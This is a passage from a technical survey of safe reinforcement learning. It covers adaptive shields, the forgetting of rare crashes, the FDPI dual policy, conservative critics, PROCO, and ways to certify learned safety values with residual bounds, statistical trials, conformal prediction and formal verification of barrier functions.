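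| Environment | Agent | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two roads | No shield | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| Choice between two roads | Adaptive shield | 0.0% | 5.12 |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | No shield | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | Adaptive shield | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | Shield with the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |

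Near the gravity well, the agent had to learn the probabilities and earned less than half of the reward it could have earned at about the same level of safety if it had known them. The shield's horizon also affected which of two roads the agent took. With a horizon of 75 steps, it took the dangerous road and failed in 40.1% of episodes, as if it had no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road.

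In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues also plot these violations but don't state totals. The environments are small, with between 202 and 2,000 states. The method relies on a known list of possible next states, which would be hard to write down for a robot with continuous motion.

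### The complete bill

Only SQRL and the model-free version of Recovery RL learn without any model. The safety layer fits a model of the margin alone, CRABS and CAPSULE fit models of the whole state, and the adaptive shield estimates transition probabilities. The implicit safe set algorithm needs a simulator or a substitute for one.

All three zeros in the table come from simulations of methods that predict the result of an action before taking it. Two of them exclude either earlier failures or violations during the training episodes. None of these papers gives a complete violation count for a physical robot that learned from its own failures.

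| Method | What the designer supplies | Failures before training | Failures during training | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | Damage signal, easier practice task | Not reported | 1% in navigation, about 5% in walking | Three kinds of simulated task |
| Recovery RL | Damage signal, recorded failures | 363–3,466 violating steps per simulated task, 649 on the robot | Plotted, no totals stated | Six simulated tasks with 10 runs each, one surgical robot with 3 runs |
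| Safety layer | Graded margin, 1,000 random episodes per task | Not reported, at most 1,000 per task | 0 in evaluation episodes, training episodes not reported | Four simulated tasks, 10 runs each |
| CRABS | Failure set, safe starting policy | Not reported | 0 | Four simulated tasks with 2–4 state variables, 4 runs each |
| Implicit safe set | Safety index, limits on speed and acceleration, next-state queries | None needed | 0 | Simulated Safety Gym tasks |
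| CAPSULE | Barrier function, one million recorded steps | Not reported | Plotted for evaluation episodes, no totals stated | Three simulated robots with speed limits, 5 runs each |
| Adaptive shield | Failure set, list of possible next states | None needed | Plotted, no totals stated; final policy unsafe in 0–8.3% of episodes | Five simulated environments with 202–2,000 states, 100 runs each |

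## Keeping the danger estimate accurate when failures become rare

Once a car has learned to stop in time, it no longer produces examples of crashes. If training continues, the network that estimates danger trains almost entirely on safe driving, and its estimates for dangerous states may get worse. The policy relies on those estimates, so the car may start to crash again. Learning from reward doesn't have this problem, because a policy collects more examples of earning reward as it improves.

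### How a network forgets a crash

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated the problem with deep Q-networks, which store the values for Q-learning in a neural network. Their simplest test had one state variable and two actions, and could be solved exactly. The agent still kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it was learning. A similar pattern appeared in CartPole.

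Part of the explanation is the *replay buffer*, the store of past steps on which the network trains. If the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps and the car takes ten steps per second, less than three hours of driving without a crash will push every crash out of it. A larger penalty for crashing doesn't help, because it leaves the buffer along with the crash.

Keeping every step only slows the forgetting. If the buffer contains 50 crashes among a million steps, about one in 78 random batches of 256 steps will include a crash. The other 77 still change the network's weights, which also determine its values near the wall. A table doesn't have this problem, since updating one entry doesn't change the others.

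### Storing the dangerous states separately

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network called the fear model:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the agent copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer, which it never empties. Earlier states go into a safe buffer.
2. The fear model trains on batches that are half danger states and half safe states. It learns to predict whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps.
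3. The agent subtracts the prediction F, multiplied by a factor λ, from its Q-learning target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The method depends heavily on the number k, called the fear radius. Lipton and colleagues found that the method seemed not to help when k was so small that the danger buffer held only states from which catastrophe was already inevitable. In the first section's example, the car crashed 25 steps after passing the last point at which it could have stopped. With k = 10, the fear model would learn to mark as dangerous only states from which the car could no longer stop in time. With k = 40, it would also mark the car as in danger at 70 m and 20 m/s, although the car needs only 40 m to stop.

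Too much fear can reduce reward, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. In the experiments, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely on the toy problems. On the Atari game Asteroids, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, they earned more reward and lost fewer lives.

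Ju and colleagues use the same idea to train the safety critic described in an earlier section. They keep safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each, because the critic could otherwise forget earlier failures.

Training on such batches makes the fear score misleading as a probability. If only one state in 1,000 is a danger state, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%, because the fear model trained as if half of all states were dangerous. This doesn't matter much for a penalty, since the designer tunes its size anyway, but it does matter if someone reads the score as the chance of a crash.

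A danger buffer also contains only failures from earlier policies. If the car crashed only at 10 m/s before it learned to drive at 20 m/s, the stored crashes don't show how much earlier it now has to brake. Some stored states may have been dangerous only because an earlier policy braked badly.

### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that the problem goes beyond forgetting. In their view, a safer policy makes danger harder to estimate in the first place, which they call the *safety paradox*. Their danger estimate is a *feasibility function*:

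$$F^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

Here N is the number of steps until policy π first violates the constraint, starting from state s. If the policy never does, N is infinite and the function is zero. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is sure to happen in 10 steps gives 0.90, and one that is sure to happen in 200 steps gives 0.13. SQRL's critic in the previous section estimates the same quantity for each action.

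*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, also uses this function. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the function and improving the policy. As in reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes reward where it can remain safe and minimizes danger everywhere else. The paper proves that, in a finite system without randomness, the safe region never shrinks and the largest error in the function is multiplied by at most γ each round. The proof assumes exact values in every state, which rules out forgetting.

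The neural version counts a state as safe if its estimated value is below 0.1. It had no violations on four control tasks with at most six state variables each, including lane keeping, where CPO violated the constraint in every test episode. On four harder Safety Gym navigation tasks, its violations were close to zero.

The case for the paradox rests on two theorems. The first considers an agent that starts K runs from the same state, counts the steps until each run fails, and averages γᴺ over the runs. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

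$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

The table shows this calculation for γ = 0.99 and K = 100. The last column gives the actual standard error in a simple case where half the runs fail one standard deviation early and the other half fail one standard deviation late.

| Steps until failure | Upper bound on the error | Actual error in the simple case |
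|---|---|---|
| Mean 10, standard deviation 5 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Mean 200, standard deviation 100 | 764% | 7.6% |

The bound grows almost a thousandfold, while the actual error grows about fifteenfold. An upper bound can grow without the error growing at all, so the theorem doesn't prove the paradox. Most of the 764% comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on K, so with a million runs the bound would still be above 750%, although the actual error would be below 0.1%.

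The theorem understates the problem in one respect, because it holds the number of runs fixed. Every run ends in a violation, so the number of violations doesn't fall as the policy gets safer. An agent limited to 20,000 steps could complete about 2,000 runs that fail after 10 steps, but only 100 that fail after 200. The actual error in the simple case would then grow nearly seventyfold, from 0.11% to 7.6%.

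The second theorem is that N varies more under a safer policy, meaning one that is less likely to get closer to a violation in the next step. For example, suppose an agent starts 10 steps from a wall and moves one step towards or away from it each time. If it moves towards the wall 90% of the time, it gets there after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. At 60%, the mean is 50 steps and the standard deviation is 35.

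The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The distance to a violation can change by only a limited amount per step.
- Far from a violation, the time the agent takes to cover the first stretch of that distance is only weakly correlated with the time it takes to cover the rest.
- Under both policies, the agent gets closer to a violation at least half of the time.
- The time to failure has a finite mean and variance, which the first theorem also requires.

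The last two assumptions exclude policies that might never fail, even though the paradox is supposed to affect policies that are almost safe. If the car has a 1% chance of crashing and otherwise drives safely forever, N is infinite 99% of the time and has no finite mean. The theorems therefore compare only policies that are certain to fail eventually.

The proof of the second theorem also seems to have a gap. It changes the policy in one state at a time and treats the variance from all other states as unchanged, but an agent that starts elsewhere may pass through the changed state. The conclusion does hold for the agent near the wall. Still, only experiments can show that the paradox matters in practice.

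### A second policy that looks for violations

Yang and colleagues respond by training a *dual policy* whose aim is to violate the constraint. Their algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), works as follows:

1. The main policy learns by feasible policy iteration.
2. The dual policy learns to maximize its own feasibility function, which means failing as soon and as surely as it can.
3. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies keeps the dual policy close to the main one, so that it finds failures near the states the main policy visits.
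4. Whenever more than 95% of recent states count as safe, the dual policy collects half of the new data. The total amount of data stays the same.

In a task with hazards on the floor, the dual policy follows a route similar to the main policy's but drives through the hazards instead of around them.

The combined data would exaggerate the main policy's danger, so the agent gives each sample from the dual policy an *importance weight*, which estimates how much more or less often the main policy would have reached that state. The agent computes this weight by dividing the main policy's probability for each action by the dual policy's and multiplying these ratios over the episode so far. A violation that the main policy would cause once in a million steps keeps roughly its true influence, but the network can learn from a thousand examples with small weights instead of waiting for one with full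 weight.

These weights can shrink quickly. If each action is 5% less likely under the main policy, the weight after 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The divergence limit is supposed to prevent this, but its default value of 5 would allow the weights to fall by a factor of about 150 per step. In practice, a limit of 5 worked well, but raising it to 10 increased the average cost from 0.3% to 6% of the cost of unconstrained PPO.

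Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 environments from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with two million steps and five runs each. Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer in nearly all environments towards the end of training. With it, the share was about ten times higher in most of them. In all four environments where Yang and colleagues measured errors in the danger estimates, the errors were tightly clustered around zero with the dual policy and much more spread out without it.

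The table shows violating steps per episode, followed by the reward, over the last tenth of training.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Without dual policy | With dual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | 5.55 / 3.8 | 0.61 / 26.5 | 0.09 / 25.8 |
| Point robot pushing a box | 5.17 / 1.9 | 0.78 / 19.1 | 0.44 / 22.7 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.22 / 1,300 | 0.09 / 5,351 | 0.01 / 5,270 |
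| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 2.67 / 2,234 | 0.00 / 2,809 | 0.00 / 2,832 |

Feasible policy iteration did much better than PPO-Lagrangian even without the dual policy. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because PPO-Lagrangian discards old data and had only a fifth of the training that the point robot received in the Safety Gym comparison. A Lagrangian method that reuses old data matched FDPI's 0.09 on the first task, but its reward was only 14.7. On the second task, a strong unconstrained algorithm with a fixed penalty added did about as well as FDPI, with 0.38 violating steps and a reward of 21.1.

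The dual policy lowered the cost in the first three rows, but only the first difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. In the fourth row, the cost was already about zero without it. The training curves are better evidence. At the end of training, the cost still spiked occasionally without the dual policy but stayed near zero with it.

The average cost also depended on how often the dual policy acted. Across eight environments, it was 0.7% of PPO's when the dual policy started acting at 98% safe states, 0.3% at 95% and 0.1% at 90%. At 50%, it rose to 2%, possibly because too much of the data then came from the dual policy. This pattern supports the claim that constraint-violating samples improve safety. But the dual policy also visits a greater variety of states, and the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from that.

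FDPI's main limitation is that the agent crashes on purpose. Yang and colleagues say they designed FDPI for training in a simulator, where extra violations do no damage. If 5% of two million training steps were violations, a physical robot would commit 100,000 of them. So the agent needs a simulator that reproduces the danger, and the dual policy can only find crashes that the simulator reproduces.

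### Grading the violations

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) also notes that feedback about safety becomes sparse as violations become rare. It replaces the yes/no damage signal in the feasibility function with a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the severity of the violation. The agent learns more from each violation, since hitting a wall at full speed now counts for more than touching it. But the number is still zero in every state without a violation, so a policy that never fails receives no signal. The practical version uses a smooth approximation that rises slightly just before the limit, which gives some early warning. This requires a graded measure of the distance to the limit, so a damage sensor isn't enough.

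The grading also makes thresholds harder to set, because a slight violation can score lower than the threshold for safe states. In an emergency-braking problem similar to the car example, Hao and colleagues' policy stayed safe from every starting state they tested and, on average, came within about 1% of the best possible performance.

### Overestimating the danger

When violations can't be made more common, the designer can at least try to make the estimate err on the side of caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, using only a damage signal. An extra training term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. An action that the policy favors but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than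 the data supports. The agent uses the critic to filter its actions, much as in SQRL.

They prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy. It has the same error term as CPO's bound but subtracts Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much an action adds to the risk. With the settings used earlier for CPO, the error term is about 1,400, so Δ would have to be about 14 to cancel it. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at these settings.

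In experiments on simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. But even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, it had quite a few failures early in training, before the critic had become accurate. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate fell below the chosen limits.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) gives a good reason to treat cost estimates more cautiously than reward estimates. Adding 5 points to every reward estimate doesn't change which action the agent picks, but subtracting 5 points from every cost estimate can make a policy over the limit look acceptable. The paper therefore trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound, which is higher when their estimates differ more. This helps less if the critics all learned from the same safe data, because their estimates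 may all be wrong in the same way.

### Generating the missing failures

An agent that learns only from recordings can't collect more violations. Its data may contain none at all, for example if a person always stopped the robot just before a collision. Some of the recorded states are then doomed, but the data has no crashes that would identify them.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a method called PROCO. A large language model generates a cost function from a description of the constraint, and is instructed to mark states close to a violation as unsafe too. PROCO checks that this function marks all of the recorded violations (up to 100) as unsafe, but only a limited share of the safe data. It then fits several models of the dynamics to the recordings and uses them to simulate short continuations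 from recorded states. Continuations that end in a violation become training data for a safety value like those in the third section.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all violations from the training data. They set aside 100 violations per task to check the cost function. The table gives averages over the tasks for three existing methods, each with and without PROCO. A cost of up to 1 counts as safe, but they divided the costs by 10, so a "safe" policy may still violate the constraint on up to ten steps per episode.

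| Method | Cost | Reward | Tasks with a safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 | 0.38 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 1.44 | 0.19 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.38 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.69 | 0.11 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.50 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.60 | 0.14 | 15 of 17 |

PROCO made all three methods much safer but cut their reward by between half and almost three quarters. CCAC, another method in the test, uses pessimistic cost estimates but had the highest average cost, 12.55, nearly half of which came from one task. It was safe on three tasks, more than any other method without PROCO, but unsafe on the other 14, so pessimism did little to make up for a lack of failure examples.

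PROCO learns models of the dynamics, but only from safe motion. That may be enough for a car, which moves the same way near a wall as anywhere else until it hits the wall. It is less likely to be enough for a walking robot, whose motion during a fall may be unlike anything in the recordings. Longer simulated continuations made policies less safe on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn. Marking states near a violation as unsafe helps because the models then don't have to predict as far ahead. Xue and colleagues also report less safe policies when DeepSeek R1 wrote the cost function than when two other language models did.

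### Noticing the problem during training

The most visible symptom is that violations fall to nearly zero and then spike late in training. Averages and final tests can hide this. Suppose 20 versions of a policy are saved late in training, of which 19 have no violations and one has 20 per episode. The average is one violation per episode, and a test of one version chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding no violations. It is better to plot the violations per episode for every saved version and look at the worst ones.

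The share of violations in the training data can give an earlier warning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the runs with late spikes typically had a share below 1%, though a share that low doesn't prove there is a problem.

An engineer can also set aside the last few steps before some early crashes, never train on them, and regularly check the critic's estimates for them. In most of these states, no policy could have prevented the crash, so the estimated danger should stay high however much the agent improves. For example, a car 35 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s will hit it within 26 steps even if it brakes fully, so with γ = 0.99 its feasibility function is at least 0.77 under any policy. If the estimate drops to 0.4, the network is forgetting.

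If that happens, the engineer can go back to an earlier version of the network and stop training. This prevents further forgetting, but the network keeps its existing errors, and the car can no longer adapt when its brakes wear.

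## Checking what an approximate value function can guarantee

Once training stops, the network's errors no longer change, so an engineer can try to find out how large they are. If the learned safety value V̂ is off by at most e in every state, a threshold of e is enough to prevent false-safe states (see the first section). But nobody knows e, because measuring it would require the exact value that the network was meant to replace.

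Even knowing the error bound e wouldn't make the backup policy reliable, because it chooses actions using the same inexact values. If each action's value is off by up to e, the action that looks best can be up to 2e worse than the best one, and this loss can recur at every step.

### From the residual to the error

The engineer can measure the *residual*, the gap between the two sides of the discounted safety equation when the network supplies the values. Write B for the operation on the right side of the equation and V_γ for its exact solution, and suppose that the residual is at most r in every state. Applying B to two functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor γ, so

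$$\max|\hat V - V_\gamma| \;\le\; \max|\hat V - B\hat V| + \max|B\hat V - BV_\gamma| \;\le\; r + \gamma \max|\hat V - V_\gamma|$$

The error in the approximate value function is at most r/(1 − γ), where r is the residual and γ is the discount factor. A residual of 0.01 with γ = 0.99 therefore allows an error of up to 1.

This is only the distance to the discounted solution, which also overstates safety, so the threshold has to cover both errors. The table applies this to the braking car at speeds up to 20 m/s, with ten decisions per second and a residual of 1 cm.

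| γ | Overstatement due to the discount | Possible network error | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.2 m | 0.1 m | 26.3 m |
| 0.99 | 5.0 m | 1 m | 6.0 m |
| 0.996 | 2.1 m | 2.5 m | 4.6 m |
| 0.999 | 0.5 m | 10 m | 10.5 m |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 m | 100 m | 100.1 m |

An intermediate γ is best here because of the trade-off described earlier between the discount's bias and the approximation error. Hsu and colleagues raise γ as high as 0.999999 in some training runs, and at that value the formula multiplies the residual by a million.

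The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that the errors at successive steps are all in the same direction. With γ = 0.999, errors of 1 cm would have to stay in the same direction for 1,000 steps to add up to 6.3 m, and the car needs only 40 steps to stop.

A bigger problem is that r has to be the largest residual in any state, while training measures an average over sampled states. An average squared residual of 0.0001 m² could come from a residual of 1 cm in every state, or from a residual of 1 m in one state out of 10,000 and zero in the rest. The second case would allow an error of 100 m with γ = 0.99.

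Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) show how misleading the average can be in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. They trained a network to minimize the residuals of the continuous-time safety equation for a simulated drone that only moves up and down. The problem has just two state variables and one adjustable parameter, but the network labeled far too many states safe. They warn that this can happen even when the training loss looks low.

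### What Hsu and colleagues measured

Hsu and colleagues checked their networks by comparing predictions with outcomes. They took many starting states, noted whether the network predicted that the agent would reach its target without failing, and then simulated the learned policy to see whether it did. They tested four systems:

- Two simulated cars move at constant speed and have to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. One can turn more sharply than the other.
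- A lunar lander with six state variables has to reach a target region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen.
- In a game between two cars, also with six state variables, an attacker tries to reach a target before a defender catches it. This test used 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, starting states.

| System | Predicted success, but failed | Predicted failure, but succeeded |
|---|---|---|
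| Car with sharp turns | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Two-car game | 23.3% | 6.7% |

An exact solution of their reach-avoid equation would have no errors in the first column, because its discount errs toward caution.

Hsu and colleagues don't state what the percentages are shares of. The first column, which they call a false-success rate, would normally be a share of the states that failed, but it could also be a share of all tested states or of those labeled successful. If half of the lander's starting states end in failure and we ignore the second column, a state labeled successful would fail with a probability of 17% under the first reading, 29% under the second and 20% under the third. All three are far too high for a robot that has to rely on the label.

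Some of these errors may come from the policy rather than the value function. If a better policy could have reached the target, the network correctly predicted that success was possible, but the agent still failed. This distinction matters little to someone who has to use the learned policy.

### Simulating the policy before trusting a state

The remedy that Hsu and colleagues propose is to treat the network as an untrusted adviser. It may suggest what to do, but a simulation decides whether the suggestion works. Their filter checks each action as follows:

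1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. A simulator computes the next state and runs the learned safe policy from there.
3. If the simulated run reaches the target without a failure, the agent executes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the agent follows the learned safe policy, which the previous check has already shown to succeed from the present state.

If the agent starts in a state that passes, it always has a tested way out. The rate of false successes fell to zero for both cars, necessarily, because the simulated run now serves as both the prediction and the outcome. The rate of false failures was 4.8% for the car with sharp turns and 2.5% for the other, presumably because the learned policy fails in some states where a better one would succeed.

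The zero holds in the simulator, but on a real car it depends on how accurate the simulator's physics is. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 5 m/s² and the real one at 4.5 m/s². From 42 m at 20 m/s, the simulated car stops 2 m short of the wall, but the real car needs 44.4 m and hits it. If the engineer knows that the simulated position is never off by more than 5 m, the filter can require the simulated car to stop at least 5 m short. Without such a bound, the check only replaces the network's unknown error with the simulator's. The check also removes much of the appeal of a model-free method, because the robot now needs a simulator while it operates.

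A simulated run also has to end in a state where the agent can remain safe, which is harder to arrange for a walking robot than for a car.

The two-car game adds an opponent, so simulating it requires a guess about how that opponent will behave. Hsu and colleagues sampled starting states from which the attacker's simulated run succeeded against the learned defender. They then tried 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of defender actions against the same attacker, in up to two rounds. In 33% of those states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. In one example, the learned defender chased the attacker immediately, while the defender that stopped it drove to block its path to the target. The true share may be higher than 33%, because the defender had to hold each action for five steps.

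### Counting trials without a failure

An engineer who lacks a good simulator can treat the whole system as a black box and test it. A basic statistical certificate takes four steps:

1. Fix the policy, the filter and every setting.
2. Choose in advance the failure rate to rule out, the confidence and the number of trials.
3. Draw each starting state independently from the conditions in which the robot will work.
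4. Run the trials and count the failures.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1% and N = 688, this is just under 0.1%. A system that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore complete 688 trials without a failure less than once in a thousand attempts. If a system does complete them, the engineer can say with 99.9% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

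| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 688 | 11.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 4.8 days |
| One in a million | 6.9 million | 13 years |

These tests need many trials mainly because failures are rare. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number.

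*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives a version that allows for failures. After k failures in N trials, it uses a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1 to describe the probability that the system stays safe. The engineer needs the same 688 trials if there are no failures, and 920 to reach the same conclusion if there is one.

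An engineer who plans 688 trials and sees a failure shouldn't extend the test to 920, because that gives a bad system a second chance to pass. If the engineer fixes the policy, the earlier clean trials can't be kept either, because they tested a different policy.

The certificate covers an average over trials, so it doesn't show that any particular state is safe. If the car approaches a wall from 41 m in only one trial out of 10,000, then 688 trials probably won't include that situation. A failure rate below 1% per trip may also be far too high, because a delivery car that makes 100 trips a day could still crash almost daily.

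### Correcting the learned value with calibration data

Trials can also show how far to raise the filter's threshold. Tabbara and colleagues do this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. It works for any network, however badly trained, though a bad network needs a larger correction. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the system with an uncorrected filter many times, and pick one random state from each run.
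2. From each of these states, run the learned safe policy and compute the safety value that it actually achieves.
3. Record by how much the network overstated this value, counting an understatement as zero.
4. Sort the overstatements and choose one near the top as the correction q.
5. Subtract q from every later prediction, and switch to the safe policy when the result is zero or less.

With 10,000 calibration states and a permitted error rate of 6%, q is the 9,401st smallest overstatement. If a new state comes from the same source as the calibration states, its overstatement is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 ranks. The probability that it exceeds q is therefore at most 600/10,001, just under 6%.

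The achieved value in step 2 is discounted, so it has the same optimistic bias as the exact solution. A run that ends in a crash can still have a positive achieved value, and in that case even a perfect correction would accept the state.

Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding another coming towards it. The system has ten state variables. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran 50 trials with each.

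| Controller | Correction q | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five together | – | 4% |

The network with the largest correction had the most violations. A larger correction makes the filter switch earlier, which should be safer, but the safe policy then takes over in states where it has had little training. Lowering the permitted error rate didn't reliably reduce violations either. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem. The calibration states came from runs with the old switching rule, and once the rule changes, the car visits different states and the argument about ranks no longer applies.

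They therefore add a second phase, in which they freeze the corrected filter and certify the complete system with fresh trials, as in the previous subsection. This certificate is valid even if the first phase corrected the filter poorly. But 50 trials give only a loose bound on the violation rate. Network 3 had one violation, and at 95% confidence its true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

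Using all five networks together gave a result close to that of the best one, without needing to know beforehand which was best. When the filter intervenes, it follows the safe policy whose network gives the highest corrected value. It accepts the task policy's action if any of the five corrected values is positive, so a single overconfident network can let a dangerous action through. Requiring all five values to be positive would be more cautious.

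Feng and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the safe set. They raise the threshold until they can certify that at most 0.1% of the states above it are unsafe, with only a 10⁻¹⁶ probability that the certificate is wrong. If the threshold were fixed in advance, about 36,800 simulated runs without a failure would be enough to support this guarantee.

The table shows how much of the state space remained in the certified set. The first method trained the network on residuals alone, and the second also used example values from a planner that tries many control sequences.

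| Simulated system | State variables | Residuals alone | With planned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a parameter | 0% | 24.6% |
| Race car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Abstract test system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

For the drone, a grid computation put the true safe set at 26.2% of the state space, so the second network kept almost all of it. The zeros mean that no part of the learned set passed the test. So an uncorrected network can have a large, plausible-looking safe set even when an engineer couldn't certify any of it.

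The 0.1% limit applies to states drawn evenly from the set, but a robot visits some states more often than others. Suppose that at 20 m/s the certified set contains every distance from 39 m to 1,039 m, and the car can't stop in time from less than 40 m. These unsafe distances make up 0.1% of the range, so the set just meets the limit. But a policy that brakes as late as the filter allows will enter the unsafe part on every approach.

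Whether a state counts as safe also depends on the time horizon. Feng and colleagues computed safety over 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, so the car at 30 m and 20 m/s would count as safe, since it takes two seconds to hit the wall. They also had known equations for all of their systems, which they used to train the networks and to simulate the test runs.

### Growing the set on one dataset and certifying it on another

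The certificates so far assume that the engineer tests a finished system. In practice, an agent may keep enlarging its safe set as it collects data. Checking the enlarged set against the same data is unreliable, because an agent that searches many candidate sets for the largest one the data support will tend to pick a set that looks safe partly by luck.

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) have the agent use one dataset to propose a larger set and a second, independent dataset to test it. The test is whether, from every state in the set, some policy keeps the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

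To test a set, the algorithm works backwards from step N. At each step it estimates the probability of staying in the set, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and keeps the best action. If the result is at least 1 − ε in every state of the set, the set passes and the agent may use it. Otherwise the agent keeps its old set. The designer chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, which limits the probability that a set passes by mistake.

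The certification data have to come from a separate copy of the environment with fresh starts, and the policy that collects them can't depend on what the agent has learned so far. Data set aside from an ordinary training run don't meet these conditions. Each new set the agent proposes also needs fresh data or a statistical correction for reusing the old data. Even with fresh data, the chance of certifying an unsafe set grows as more unsafe sets are tested. If the agent proposes 20 unsafe sets and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

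The choice of N also matters. Hashimoto and colleagues write their online algorithm for N = 1, so the guarantee covers only the next step. With ε = 1%, repeating a one-step guarantee 100 times ensures only a 37% probability of staying inside throughout.

The method works without equations of motion, but it needs a list of features whose weighted sum, with unknown weights, gives the transition probabilities. Nobody can confirm that such a list is correct for a real robot. The method also assumes a finite number of actions and an initial safe set, and it covers continuous states with a grid.

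The experiment used a variant of MountainCar, a task with two state variables in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Each count in the table is out of 30 runs. DQN is the deep Q-network from the previous section, and SARSA is a related method that learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes.

| Agent | Runs with no violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
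| DQN | 9 | 23 |
| DQN with the filter | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA with the filter | 30 | 20 |

The filter clearly helped, although 30 clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to 9.5% per run at 95% confidence.

### Proving the barrier condition at every state

*Formal verification* replaces sampling with a proof that covers every state in a region. For a barrier function, the proof has to show that the set where the function is nonnegative contains no failures and that some control can always keep the system inside. If time is continuous, the second condition only has to hold on the set's boundary, because the system can't leave the set without crossing the boundary.

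Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, do this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is made of many linear pieces, like a surface assembled from flat tiles. Within each piece, its slope is constant, which makes the barrier condition much easier to check. The procedure is:

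1. Divide the state space into boxes and compute bounds on the network's output in each. Discard every box that can't contain a zero.
2. List the linear pieces that cross the boundary in the remaining boxes.
3. For each piece, and for each place where pieces meet, search for a state where no permitted control satisfies the condition. Search also for failures inside the set.

If an exhaustive search finds no counterexample, the set is safe. The condition is exact, so it doesn't reject valid barriers.

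The places where pieces meet need their own check, as a small example from the paper shows. The safe set is a diamond around the origin, and the system moves according to

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2$$

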